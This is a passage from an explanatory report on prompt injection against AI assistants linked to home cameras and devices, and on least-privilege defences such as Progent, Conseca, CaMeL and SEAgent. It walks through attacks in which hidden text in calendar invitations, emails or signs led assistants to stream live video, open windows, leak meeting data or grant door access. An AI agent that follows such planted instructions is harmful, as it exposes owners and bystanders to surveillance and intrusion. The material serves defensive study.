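The reporting threshold leaves out some serious flaws too. The Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. If DJI is right that nearly all the activity came from researchers, the Romo flaw might not have met that test, although DJI might still have had to report it as a severe incident. When a report is due, the maker must also inform affected users, but a courier whose face appears in stolen doorbell footage is not a user and would probably never hear about it.

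## Prompt injection against assistants that control sensors

If a home camera's owner connects it to an AI agent that also reads messages from strangers, a stranger can hide instructions in a message that make the agent share video of the living room. This can happen even if the camera has a strong password, current firmware and a well-run cloud service. The agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

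### Why valid permissions don't help

Suppose the owner in the parcel example also connects the agent to their email to match delivery notices with the doorbell's events. A stranger sends an email that looks like a delivery notice but also contains instructions. The agent has to read the email to answer the owner's question, and the model receives the question and the stranger's text as one sequence of words. If the agent follows the stranger's instructions, it might fetch a clip from the living-room camera and attach it to a reply.

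Every check succeeds because the access token is genuine, its scope includes the living-room camera, and the email account belongs to the owner. These checks establish which program is making the request and what the owner allows it to do, but they can't establish whether the owner or an attacker wanted the clip, because the tool call looks the same in both cases.

Web developers had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, such as a search box. They largely solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats submitted text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far.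 Nothing inside the model marks one part of that text as instructions and another as data. The article therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Google DeepMind (2025) says more mildly that models "sometimes struggle" to tell a user's instructions from commands in the data they retrieve. The two accounts are compatible because training can make a model much better at ignoring a stranger's instructions without giving the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does.

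### The calendar-invitation study

The best-known demonstration on a consumer assistant is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The researchers tested the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, all built on Google's Gemini models. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what was on the calendar that week. They used only their own accounts and homes.

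The study describes 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Threat class | How it works | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Hidden text affects the current conversation | Abusive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Hidden text enters the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation in later conversations |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleted or added calendar events |
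| Automatic agent invocation | The text leads the assistant to start a different agent | Opened windows, a boiler switched on, lights switched on or off |
| Automatic app invocation | The text leads the assistant to open another app on the phone | A file download, the user's location, live video, stolen meeting details, stolen emails, a self-spreading attack |

The evidence is stronger for some scenarios than for others. The researchers filmed the assistant opening windows and starting a video stream. For disinformation, the paper relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration. It presents the self-spreading attack as something attackers could build from the email theft.

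In the video scenario, the assistant opened Zoom on an Android phone, joined a meeting the attacker controlled, and sent it live video of the user. The assistant relied on the camera permission the user had already given Zoom.

Google had tried to keep the parts of its assistant separate. A central model, the orchestrator, planned each task and assigned parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, the home and the phone's apps. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the user, so the instructions hidden in the invitation reached it anyway. The home devices and the video call started only after the user's next reply, so the user had little reason to connect them with the invitation.

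An attacker needed only the victim's email address. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from people they know, which would block many strangers. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default setting, and that a spouse, a colleague or a former friend would pass the filter. The second point matters a lot for cameras, because people who want to watch a particular home often know who lives there. In the plate-reader abuse cases, many of the officers searched for partners or former partners.

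### How the study scored the video scenario

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cybersecurity risks. It rates each attack's impact and likelihood, then combines the two ratings using a matrix.

The overall impact rating is the highest of four ratings. The video scenario was rated negligible for financial and safety impact, and minor for operational impact because the user can easily end the call. Its privacy impact was rated critical, as it was for any live recording of the user, so the scenario received an overall rating of critical.

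Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The factors were scored once for the assistants as found and again on the assumption that Google had added five defences.

| Factor | Before | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (degree-level computing) | 1 (doctoral-level AI) |
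| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| **Average** | **15 ÷ 6 = 2.5** | **7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17** |
| **Likelihood** | **Very likely** | **Unlikely** |
| **Risk, given critical impact** | **Critical** | **Medium** |

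Both results are close to a boundary. The "very likely" rating starts at an average of 2.4, so one point less on any factor would have given an average of 2.33 and reduced the risk from critical to very high. The "unlikely" rating ends at 1.2. If an attacker could get past the defences with one specialised processor instead of a cluster, the average would rise to 1.33 and raise the remaining risk from medium to high.

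The paper rates 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical, but its own list puts ten of the 14 in that range, which is 71 per cent. The researchers may have counted the video scenario twice, since they carried it out with both an invitation and an email. That would give 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. With the defences in place, all 14 threats fall to between very low and medium, entirely because the likelihood scores drop, as the impact ratings stay the same.

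Nassi and colleagues chose the scale and did all the scoring themselves. They wanted to give the industry a "wake-up call", which could have inclined them to score the risks high. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, and none of its six factors covers how often an attempt works. The later scores are weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because Nassi and colleagues judged how hard the five defences would be to beat without building them or retesting Google's assistants. The demonstrations don't depend on the scoring, and they show that a calendar invitation could start a camera.

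### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, which Google published that June, describes five layers of protection for Gemini. In a statement included in Nassi and colleagues' paper, Google mentioned three kinds of change made in response to the study.

The assistant now asks the user to confirm sensitive operations, including those that control devices or move between apps. This is the most relevant change for cameras because it applies to the action the assistant is about to take, whatever wording prompted it. A user who asked only about next week's meetings would probably notice if the assistant then asked to start a video call. The protection weakens if confirmations are so frequent that people stop reading them. It may also miss requests that only read data, such as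 one for a summary of old camera footage.

Google also improved its handling of web links. Gemini checks links against a list of unsafe sites, removes suspicious ones and refuses to load images from outside addresses. These checks block a method used in the study, where the assistant leaked meeting titles and email subjects by adding them to a web address and opening it. They don't stop information from leaking through a video call or a clip attached to an email.

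The third change added content classifiers, which are models trained to find malicious instructions in material such as emails and files and remove them before Gemini reads the rest. Classifiers can block attacks that no one has written a rule for, but they can also miss them.

Google calls the techniques in the study "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It says it validated the fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. That is a reasonable first test, but it reveals little about how the fixes would fare against an attacker who knows the defences and designs around them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to get around 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the majority had originally reported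 attack success rates near zero.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another attack that began with a calendar invitation (SecurityWeek, *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*). When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event that the attacker could read, and gave the user a harmless answer. The hidden text resembled an ordinary request, so a filter had little to detect. Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 study, according to Android Authority. Google has since fixed this flaw too.

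Miggo's attack did not involve a camera, but it casts doubt on the study's later scores. Those scores were based on the assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of processors and months of preparation, whereas SecurityWeek describes Miggo's hidden text as simple. This doesn't refute the scores directly, because Google's real defences differ from the five that Nassi and colleagues had in mind, but it suggests that people can easily overestimate the difficulty of an attack in advance. The link checks would not have helped either, because the data left through the calendar itself.

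In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, acknowledges that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes a cycle in which staff, automated tools and paid outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google then generates variations on them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. Some defences are fixed rules about links, confirmations and which tools may follow one another, which staff can change quickly without retraining a model. Google tests each change by running simulated attacks with and without it. Gavish says that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the assistant has become.

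These defences are part of Gemini. An owner who connects a different agent through Home MCP relies on whatever defences that agent's developer has built and on Google's server, which may refuse some requests.

### How often attacks succeed

A public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes, measured how often indirect prompt injections succeed against AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it.

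About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable group, at 4.82 per cent. This group most closely resembles a household assistant and included some home-automation tasks, but it also covered shopping, healthcare and finance.

The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study longer exchanges.

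In another respect, a success rate per attempt understates the danger, because most attempts in a competition are experiments that fail. When the researchers reran each successful attack on the model it had originally worked against, it succeeded again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker can practise on their own account with the assistant the victim uses, then send the victim only the version that works. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack, but failures on the attacker's account would not appear in the victim's logs.

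Attacks also carry over between models. The few that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. But newer models can be much more resistant. In a test with 2,679 attacks saved from the competition, 16 per cent worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By July 2026 the best models had improved further. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan's benchmark results for the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts.

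| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If each attempt had succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have been about 3 per cent against Opus 5 and 38 per cent against GPT 5.6 Sol. The measured figures are lower, probably because a model that resists one attack in a given situation tends to resist similar ones. Even so, making 15 attempts instead of one multiplied the attacker's chance of success by ten against Opus 5 and by more than six against GPT 5.6 Sol.

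A household's risk from prompt injection depends heavily on which model its assistant uses. The two less capable versions of GPT 5.6 did worse than Sol, with attack success rates of 30.4 and 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts. An assistant that handles dozens of small requests a day may well run on a cheaper model like these.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on how it operates. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That is a big improvement, although a true failure rate of about 2 per cent could still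 produce this result if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the same outside benchmark.

Benchmarks of this kind go out of date as attackers learn, so Gray Swan keeps repeating the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rounds held in June, July and August 2026 and a new contest aimed at deployed agent software. Such a contest can test the model together with the developer's confirmation steps and filters, which is closer to what protects a home.

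### When the sensor carries the instruction

A camera or microphone can also deliver an attacker's instructions. Nassi and colleagues note that prompt injection can use images or audio as well as text, and cite earlier studies in which researchers misled models with instructions encoded in pictures and sound clips. A doorbell camera records whatever anyone holds up to it, and a smart speaker picks up sound from the television and voices through an open window.

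A prompt injection can reach an agent that never sees the camera image. If a hub writes descriptions of recorded events, a description might quote the words on a sign or a parcel label, and a transcript of a recording contains whatever somebody said. The agent then reads a stranger's words as text from the owner's own hub, which it may have more reason to trust than an email from an unknown sender. Stored events could also prolong the risk, because an agent that looks back through two months of doorbell history could read text that someone showed the camera weeks earlier.

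By the calendar study's measure, an attack through a doorbell would require even less knowledge, because a person at the front door doesn't need the owner's email address. A doorbell also has no setting that admits only known senders. But the attacker has to go to the home, which is slower and riskier than sending a thousand calendar invitations. An attack that uses sound might reach smart speakers in many homes with a single broadcast.

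The competition offers only a loose comparison for camera images. Attacks on agents that read screenshots succeeded 3.13 per cent of the time, with the instructions placed in parts of a page such as sidebars and advertisements. Camera attacks would probably be harder, though the screenshot figure can't show by how much. An agent that operates a computer has to read the text on the screen, and that text is sharp. A doorbell image may be dark or blurred, and an agent looking for a parcel has less reason to read a sign.

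Some defences carry over to sensors better than others. A confirmation before the assistant unlocks a door works the same way whether the instruction came from an email or a poster. A classifier has to recognise the instruction, and one trained on emails and files might not examine a video frame. One of the five defences that Nassi and colleagues assumed would compare what the assistant does with and without the outside material, and check with the user when the results differ. This works for a question about meetings, since answering it should never involve opening a window, but it works less well for a camera, because an owner who wants the porch light to come on when a courier arrives is asking for an action that depends on the footage.

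Software can label every incoming email as untrusted, but it can't do the same with all the audio a smart speaker picks up, because the owner also gives commands by voice. Recognising the owner's voice would help distinguish those commands from other speech, but an attacker could play a recording of it. Unapproved instructions can also come from people who aren't attackers, such as a guest who says "turn the cameras off" as a joke.

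## Least-privilege designs for agents

Even the models that best resist prompt injection sometimes follow hidden instructions, and the damage then depends on what the agent can do. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can read only today's parcel events learns when a parcel came, whereas an agent with access to every tool in the house could give the attacker footage of the living room.

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit an agent's permissions to roughly what its current request needs. Most put a checker between the model and its tools, so that ordinary software makes the final decision about tool use. The published tests cover email, banking, travel, office software and a few smart locks. None included a camera or microphone, so conclusions about sensors have to rest on results from other tools.

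### Why agents usually hold every tool

Unlike a phone app, an agent has no fixed set of jobs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the model in effect writes a new program for each request. Whoever sets up the agent must therefore choose its permissions before knowing what it will be asked to do. Giving it every tool is the only choice certain to cover every request, and this is Home Assistant's default.

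In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the minimum for a request as the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that fulfils what the user asked, and call any action outside that set privilege escalation. For the parcel request, the set might contain just two calls, one to read the doorbell's parcel events and one to message the owner. But an agent that accepts any request needs every tool over time, because each tool belongs to some request's minimum set. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum for a particular request may be unknown in advance, so a real system has to estimate it.

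The estimate of which permissions an agent needs may also have to change partway through. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could clear the agent's context before working out new permissions, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to choose new permissions while that context contains text written by strangers.

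Text that an agent reads during a task is sometimes a good reason to do more than it was asked. If an issue it is working on depends on another one, a helpful agent would read both. It would then be following an instruction it found during the task, which is also how prompt injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the instruction came from and how much it changes the task, but current agents have no reliable way to establish the source.

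### Rules checked on every tool call

One simple remedy is to have a model pick the tools a request needs and hide the rest before the agent starts. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Averaged over four groups of tasks, hiding tools cut successful attacks from 44.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.8 to 71.2 per cent. The method is also too coarse for many homes. If one tool reads events from every camera, an agent that needs the doorbell camera must be given access to all of them.

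*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses finer rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as who may receive a message. A module between the agent and its tools checks every call against the current policy. It applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an explanation and can try another approach.

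A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. The email's only task is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

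In Progent, a policy change counts as a narrowing and takes effect automatically if the new policy allows no tool call that the old one blocked. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Progent checks for such calls with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Switching an agent's access from the doorbell camera to the living-room camera would need approval, even though the agent would still have only one camera.

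This prevents a manipulated model from adding permissions without approval. The model could still remove permissions, because changes that narrow access take effect automatically. A hidden instruction might therefore stop an agent from checking the doorbell.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

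Shi and colleagues obtained these figures while approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore made no difference, and the low rates are evidence that the model wrote good policies, not that the approval step works. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Few owners are likely to be that careful, given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

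Progent requires extra calls to a language model and sometimes interrupts the user. Only 6 per cent of policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so an owner who reviewed those changes would see fairly few prompts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a hostile tool result could cause an update to loosen the limits. The approval step addresses the second problem only if somebody reads the requests.

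### The parcel policy

For the parcel request, the policy could look like this:

```
POLICY: parcels today
Expires: today at 20:00
Anything not allowed below: refuse

ALLOW read_events
  IF device is "front doorbell"
  AND event type is "package"
  AND all requested times are today, 08:00 to 18:00

ALLOW send_message
  IF recipient is the owner
```

The agent's access is read-only because no rule allows a command that changes a device. The delivery hours add little protection as long as the hub recognises parcels correctly, but they limit the damage if it misclassifies an evening visitor's shopping bag as a parcel. The policy works only if the hub reports parcels as a separate type of event, which not every hub does.

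Suppose the owner asks at 14:15 whether the parcel has come, and the agent makes three requests:

1. It asks for package events from the front doorbell between 08:00 and 14:15. The policy is still in force and every condition matches, so the checker **permits** the request. The hub returns one event, at 14:10.
2. It asks for recent events from the living-room camera, to see whether somebody has brought the box inside. The tool is the same but the device doesn't match, so the checker **refuses**. The agent may have had a perfectly good reason, and the owner can still approve a wider policy.
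3. It tries to send the arrival time to an address from an email that looked like a delivery notice. The recipient isn't the owner, so the checker **refuses**.

After 20:00 the checker blocks every call, so an agent the owner has forgotten about has no access overnight. Progent's published rules check tool names and arguments but not the time of day, so another mechanism would have to enforce the cutoff, such as an access token that expires at 20:00.

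The checker is useful only if the agent can't bypass it. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an MCP server, so an owner can add it without changing the agent. Shi and colleagues note that the proxy can't control tools built into the agent. Only the proxy should hold the hub's token, so that the agent can't use the token to contact the hub directly.

### Who writes the policy?

Few owners would write rules like these for every question they ask. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and "trusted context". This context is information that the agent's developer considers safe from tampering by outsiders, such as the user's name, the date and the names of folders. The model never receives the results of tool calls, so hidden text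 in an email can't influence the policy.

The policy lists which tools the agent may use, with conditions on their arguments and a plain-language reason for each. Ordinary code checks every proposed action against the conditions. If the code blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on a Linux computer with file and email tools, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran 20 tasks five times under four policies.

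| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, blocks only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, blocks every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Neither fixed policy was both safe and usable, which supports writing a policy for each task. But the security evidence is thin, because it comes from a single planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. Writing a policy can take several seconds, which an owner would notice when switching on a light but probably not when asking about a parcel.

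In this test, a policy that blocked every change kept the agent from finishing anything. The same policy would still be far too loose for cameras, because an agent that only reads can watch the living room. A similar concern applies to Progent's AgentDojo test, in which Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. A developer who copied that setting for a home would need to class every camera as sensitive.

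Conseca's published example also shows how a generated policy can be too broad. A user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model's written explanation limits recipients to the user's list of colleagues, but the condition it wrote accepts any address at the company. The prototype expresses conditions as text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. In a home, a pattern that accepts any device with "door" in its name would match both the front doorbell and the indoor camera.

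Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that a policy's reasons match its conditions, and few households have such an expert. An owner could read the policy before approving it, but would probably read only the reasons.

A generated policy can also be too narrow. Some of Conseca's failed tasks needed a harmless step, such as creating an empty file, that the policy had left out. The model that writes the policy also can't predict what the agent will need if the user asks it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, because that model isn't allowed to read the email.

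For risky actions such as unlocking a door, Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add hand-written policies or ask the user to confirm. Progent supports hand-written rules that apply to every task and that no generated policy can override. An owner could use one to forbid all agents from reading the living-room camera. Writing that rule once is much less work than checking a new policy for each request, and the rule would still protect guests when the model generates a faulty policy.

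### When permitted calls combine into a leak

Suppose the parcel policy lets the agent open the courier's tracking page as well as read doorbell events. A hijacked agent could add the event times to a web address and open it, much as meeting titles were leaked in the calendar-invitation study. If the rule for web pages is loose, neither reading the events nor opening the address breaks the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks each action separately and can miss such combinations.

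CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks data from one tool call to the next. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it uses two models. The privileged model plans the task from the user's request, without seeing untrusted material. The quarantined model reads that material and extracts structured values from it, such as a name in an email. An interpreter runs the plan as a program and tags values with their source. Before a tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

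For the parcel request, the program might fetch the doorbell's events, have the quarantined model check whether one shows a parcel, and message the owner if so. Text on a sign at the front door would reach only the quarantined model. It might cause a false report of a parcel, but it couldn't add a step that opens the living-room camera, because the program was complete before any model processed the doorbell's data. A policy function could also keep doorbell data out of web addresses, which would stop the leak through the tracking page.

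Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the planning model never receives the private material, so it can run in the cloud while a smaller model examines that material locally. A household could use a capable cloud model without sending it any footage.

A fixed plan doesn't guarantee that the values in it are correct. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a smart home where the owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. Ji and colleagues describe no policy function that limited where the ID could come from. Rejecting every ID from a message would have blocked the owner's request too, so a policy function would have to compare the ID with something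 the owner already trusts, such as a saved contact.

Policy functions can also make an agent much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which every attack failed with the policy checks on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, some injections succeeded. Two of them got around the separation between planning and data because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and ran the matching tool. In the same comparison, Randori blocked nearly all attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed, so the drop may be specific to CaMeL's design.

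CaMeL needs more preparation than a simple rule checker does. The planner writes code to handle a tool's reply before seeing one, so developers must document the format of every reply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a doorbell that reports a type and a time, but less so for a hub with dozens of devices from different makers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features make the plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

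### Labels on tools and data

SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues propose, also follows information between calls, but it doesn't need a complete plan. It uses mandatory access control, an approach in which the system enforces central rules that individual programs can't relax. Each tool has five labels:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
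- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results contain personal data
- whether its results are trustworthy.

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between the user, the agent and the tools. When the agent calls a tool, a decision engine looks for a path in the graph that matches a rule. Depending on the rule, the engine blocks the call, asks the user or allows the call. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent would block it.

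One of SEAgent's published rules blocks an agent from sending email after it has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If doorbell clips were labeled as such data, the agent couldn't email one to a stranger, no matter how many steps came between retrieving the clip and sending the email. It also couldn't email one to the owner unless someone added an exception for the owner's address, which SEAgent's rule language allows.

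The published rules seem to leave a gap for cameras. The main rule against prompt injection covers untrusted results from "external" tools, but the labelling guide classes cameras as "physical", so an instruction on a sign at the front door would not trigger it. The rule about email wouldn't stop the agent from posting the clip on a website, and SEAgent would allow the post because no rule matched. Extending the main rule to physical tools would close this gap. Ji and colleagues mention a camera only in examples that show a model how to do its job. One of these examples labels the results of a tool that turns a camera on as trustworthy and free of personal data, because the tool reports only whether it succeeded. A tool that returned the picture would need different labels.

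Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and then corrected them by hand. The model's labels closely matched the corrected ones overall, but matched least on sensitivity, the label that matters most for deciding which cameras to protect.

With these labels, none of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.1 per cent against an undefended agent. None succeeded in InjecAgent either, a benchmark whose tools include smart locks and an indoor robot. Ji and colleagues chose the rules with these types of attack in mind, so the results show that the rules cover the benchmarks, but not that they would cover a new kind of tool.

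They measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a set of tasks that need one or more tools.

| Tools needed | Correct calls, undefended | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Time, undefended | Time, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% | 10.4 s | 11.2 s |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 15.5 s | 12.8 s |

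Some results are better with SEAgent and others are worse, so it seems to have little effect on performance when it handles a single request. Its memory component, which carries information between requests, reduces performance more. In a separate test with that component on, correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the alarms, but SEAgent would then trust text that almost anyone can edit.

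### Giving each task its own short-lived agent

AgentSandbox, a framework by Zhang and colleagues, divides work between a persistent agent and temporary ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a new agent that lasts only until the task ends. A data minimiser selects which parts of the profile the new agent receives. A firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between that agent and outside services, and a filter checks the temporary agent's answer before the persistent agent reads it.

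For the parcel request, the persistent agent might have access to the owner's order history and holiday dates. The short-lived agent would need only the fact that a parcel is due today. If a hidden instruction took it over, it couldn't reveal the holiday dates because it had never received them, and the instruction would disappear when the agent shut down. The agent's access would also end automatically, provided that the system cancels its access token at shutdown.

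The data minimiser's decisions are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule because the system adjusts the minimiser's prompts after each task, using a score that rewards both privacy and task success. If sharing more data helps to finish tasks, these adjustments could lead the minimiser to share too much. The firewall's rules don't adapt in this way, so they would still apply.

AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo to 4.3 per cent. It completed 82.0 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, close to the undefended agent's 83.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues state that 58.84 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, but their detailed results average 44.35 per cent. The higher number equals the average share of tasks that the undefended agent completed while under attack, so they probably copied it from the wrong column. The main test used only one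 style of attack, a message telling the agent to do something else before the user's task. Running a new agent and several checks for every request takes more computation, which may be hard to justify for a question as small as whether a parcel has arrived.

### Agents that work through a screen

These designs work best when each tool call has a clear meaning. A checker can judge a request to read the front doorbell's events, but not a click at a given point on the screen, because the same click might log in, delete a file or open a camera feed, depending on what the screen shows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't handle such actions yet, and suggest limiting the agent's clicks to part of the screen. That might keep the agent from operating a camera app, but it would still see the camera's picture in its screenshots if the app was open.

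Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the messages between the browser and a website. These messages have a clear meaning whatever the agent clicked, so a rule could stop the agent from requesting the living-room camera through a hub's web page. The rules depend on information from the website's developers. Foerster and colleagues note that desktop programs have no equivalent layer where a checker could intercept the agent's actions.

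Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. The planner has no access to the screen, so it must write a plan in advance with a branch for each foreseeable situation. A separate vision model checks the screen, for example to determine whether a login page is open, and the interpreter uses the results to choose between branches. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

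The isolation made the agent much less capable. Foerster and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Given up to five attempts at each task, the isolated agent completed 62 (57 per cent) of the 109 tasks that the frontier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. On the first attempt it completed 31 (28 per cent). It used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as the unprotected agent. A version that planned one step at a time used 29.6 times as many.

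An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two defences, one that checked the page's code and one that used a second model, and found attacks that got past both. A plan with a branch for approving camera prompts could be vulnerable to a fake prompt in the same way.

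A screen is often one of several routes to the same device. An agent that can't get a clip through the hub's MCP server might get it from the hub's app or by running a script. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose listing every route to an action and applying the same policy to all of them. If the policy allows a request, the system issues a ticket that works once and on one route only, so an agent that switches from the hub's MCP server to its app needs a new one. Just before the action, the system checks that the permission hasn't expired and that nothing relevant has changed. It also records when an agent has read confidential data, so it can block a later message that would send the data outside.

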